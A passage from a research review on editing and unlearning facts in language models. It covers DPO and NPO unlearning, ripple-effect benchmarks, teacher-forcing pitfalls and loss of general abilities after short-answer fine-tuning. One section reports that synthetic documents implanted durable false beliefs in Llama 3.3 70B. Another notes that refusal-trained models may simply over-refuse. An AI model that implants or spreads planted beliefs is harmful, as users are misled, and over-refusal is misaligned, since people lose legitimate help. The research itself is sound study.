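| SFT on refusals | 51.7 | 74.1 | 85.1 |
| DPO, refusals preferred | 45.2 | 68.9 | 91.8 |
| DPO, invented answers preferred | 36.8 | 41.0 | 44.9 |
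| SFT on invented facts | 62.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |

NPO removed about as many of the target facts as DPO with invented answers did, but it lowered accuracy on other facts by 19 points, compared with 51 for DPO. Ye and colleagues define the retain cost as the accuracy lost on other facts divided by the accuracy lost on the targets. It was 0.33 for NPO, 0.92 for DPO with invented answers and 1.30 for SFT on invented facts.

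DPO did much less damage when the positives were refusals, so the content of the positives seems to matter more than the contrastive loss. DPO with invented answers lowered Mistral-7B's HaluEval score even further, from 81.9% to 33.5%. Ye and colleagues point out that Llama's higher scores after refusal training may only reflect over-refusal.

They suggest that much of the damage comes from contradictions in the training text. The invented facts were written independently, so one passage might say that King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Nearly half the pairs of invented passages pushed the parameters in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

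But making the invented facts consistent did not reduce the damage to other facts. In that experiment, removing the contradictions lowered accuracy on the targets from 48.8% to 37.6%, so forgetting became more complete, but accuracy on other facts barely changed, from 57.2% to 56.6%. Contradictions seem to have made forgetting less effective without causing most of the side effects.

Correcting a fact with a true gold answer should be safer, since it does not train the model to make things up. Many knowledge-editing experiments use invented facts, so they may overstate the damage from true corrections. Wrong gold answers in a dataset would bring back some of the risk.

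### Whether the consequences follow

A change to one fact should also change the facts that depend on it. Researchers call these changes ripple effects and often test them with the RippleEdits benchmark. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should also change its answer about the sibling of the label's founder. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother.

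*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 separate edits with three methods that write facts directly into the parameters.

| Method | Facts about the new answer (%) | Subject described, not named (%) | Unrelated facts about the subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 25.6 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2 | 0.0 | 59.7 |
| SUIT | 49.7 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

The zeros make sense because these methods, like ROME, attach the new fact to the subject's name, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince". The model may identify the founder only in layers after the one that holds the edit.

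In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effect for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did change, but so did 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. The unwanted changes were more common when the keys of those facts were close to the key of the edited fact, as Kaplan and colleagues found for SFT. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not vary the closeness.

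Training on varied text leads a model to use a fact in more contexts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each belief, they trained the model on 40,000 documents written by another model, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

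The trained model usually applied the false belief in these tasks. It also tended to keep the belief when told it had been trained on something false, or when a second model argued against it for four turns. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout. Variety in the documents was a main reason the training worked, and paraphrases of a single description worked less well. As a side effect, the model brought up the new belief in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers marked the documents with a tag and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

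Some tests of edited facts are too easy because they use teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it predicts each next word. If the correct answer is "Punta Gorda", a model that would answer "Belmopan" on its own can still get credit for predicting "Gorda" after "Punta". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method scored lower when the model had to write the whole answer itself, and that the weakest methods lost the most.

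### Short answers and lost abilities

Training on short factual answers can also change how a model performs on other tasks. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small chat models on 9,600 questions and answers from recent biomedical articles or from technical documents. They then tested the models on instruction following, mathematics, reasoning, programming and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

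SFT lowered scores on the four tests that require a written answer by 35 points on average. The median answer on the instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lowercase encouraging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On the reasoning test, the share of answers from which the program could not extract a result rose from 6% to 45%, so part of the drop came from the format rather than the reasoning.

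To prevent this, Shi and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied the text it applied to. The table gives averages, in percentage points, over three models and two sets of facts.

| Text covered by the penalty | Gain on the new facts | Average loss on the five tests | Loss on instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 | 44.9 |
| The factual answers being trained | 14.0 | 20.6 | 43.3 |
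| Text the model wrote without a prompt | 15.6 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 | About 3 |

Their method, InstructReplay, is in the last row. Before training, the model answers 9,600 general instructions once. The dataset's answers to the same instructions were less effective. In a version that trained on the answers as ordinary text, the average loss was 7.5 points with the dataset's answers and 3.1 with the model's own.

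A penalty on the training answers did little here, although it worked well for Kaplan and colleagues. The results probably differ because they measured its effect on held-out questions with the same form as the training questions, so the penalty could protect those answers too. It does much less for a letter or a mathematical proof, which has little in common with a short factual answer.

### What an average can hide

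In the same experiment, Shi and colleagues found that SFT lowered the MMLU score by only 0.4 points, so MMLU alone would not have shown the collapse in the other test scores. They scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which did not require the models to write anything.

General benchmarks also contain few questions about any one subject. If a test of 1,000 questions has five about Belize and training makes the model get all five wrong, the average falls by at most half a point, and small gains elsewhere can cancel that. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested for such local damage in eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each produced by a different method for unlearning dangerous biology. Its roughly 353,000 questions cover topics at increasing distances from those to be forgotten. Accuracy fell most on nearby topics and, for nearly all the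 methods, recovered further away. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found little loss.

Even on a single subject, losses and gains can cancel out in a model's overall accuracy. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare the answers to each question before and after training, and count separately those that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. For example, if a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before training, then gets 100 of those wrong and 100 others right afterward, its accuracy is still 70%, but it has forgotten one in seven of the answers it used to get right.

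On multiple-choice tests, some of these losses are lucky guesses that later failed. If each question has k options and accuracy is a before training and b after, Harmon and colleagues estimate their share of all questions as

(1 − a)/(k − 1) · (1 − b)

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 30 of the 1,000 questions. The other 70 losses would be real. The estimate assumes that a model either has learned the answer or picks an option at random, so it is less reliable when the model consistently picks the same wrong option.
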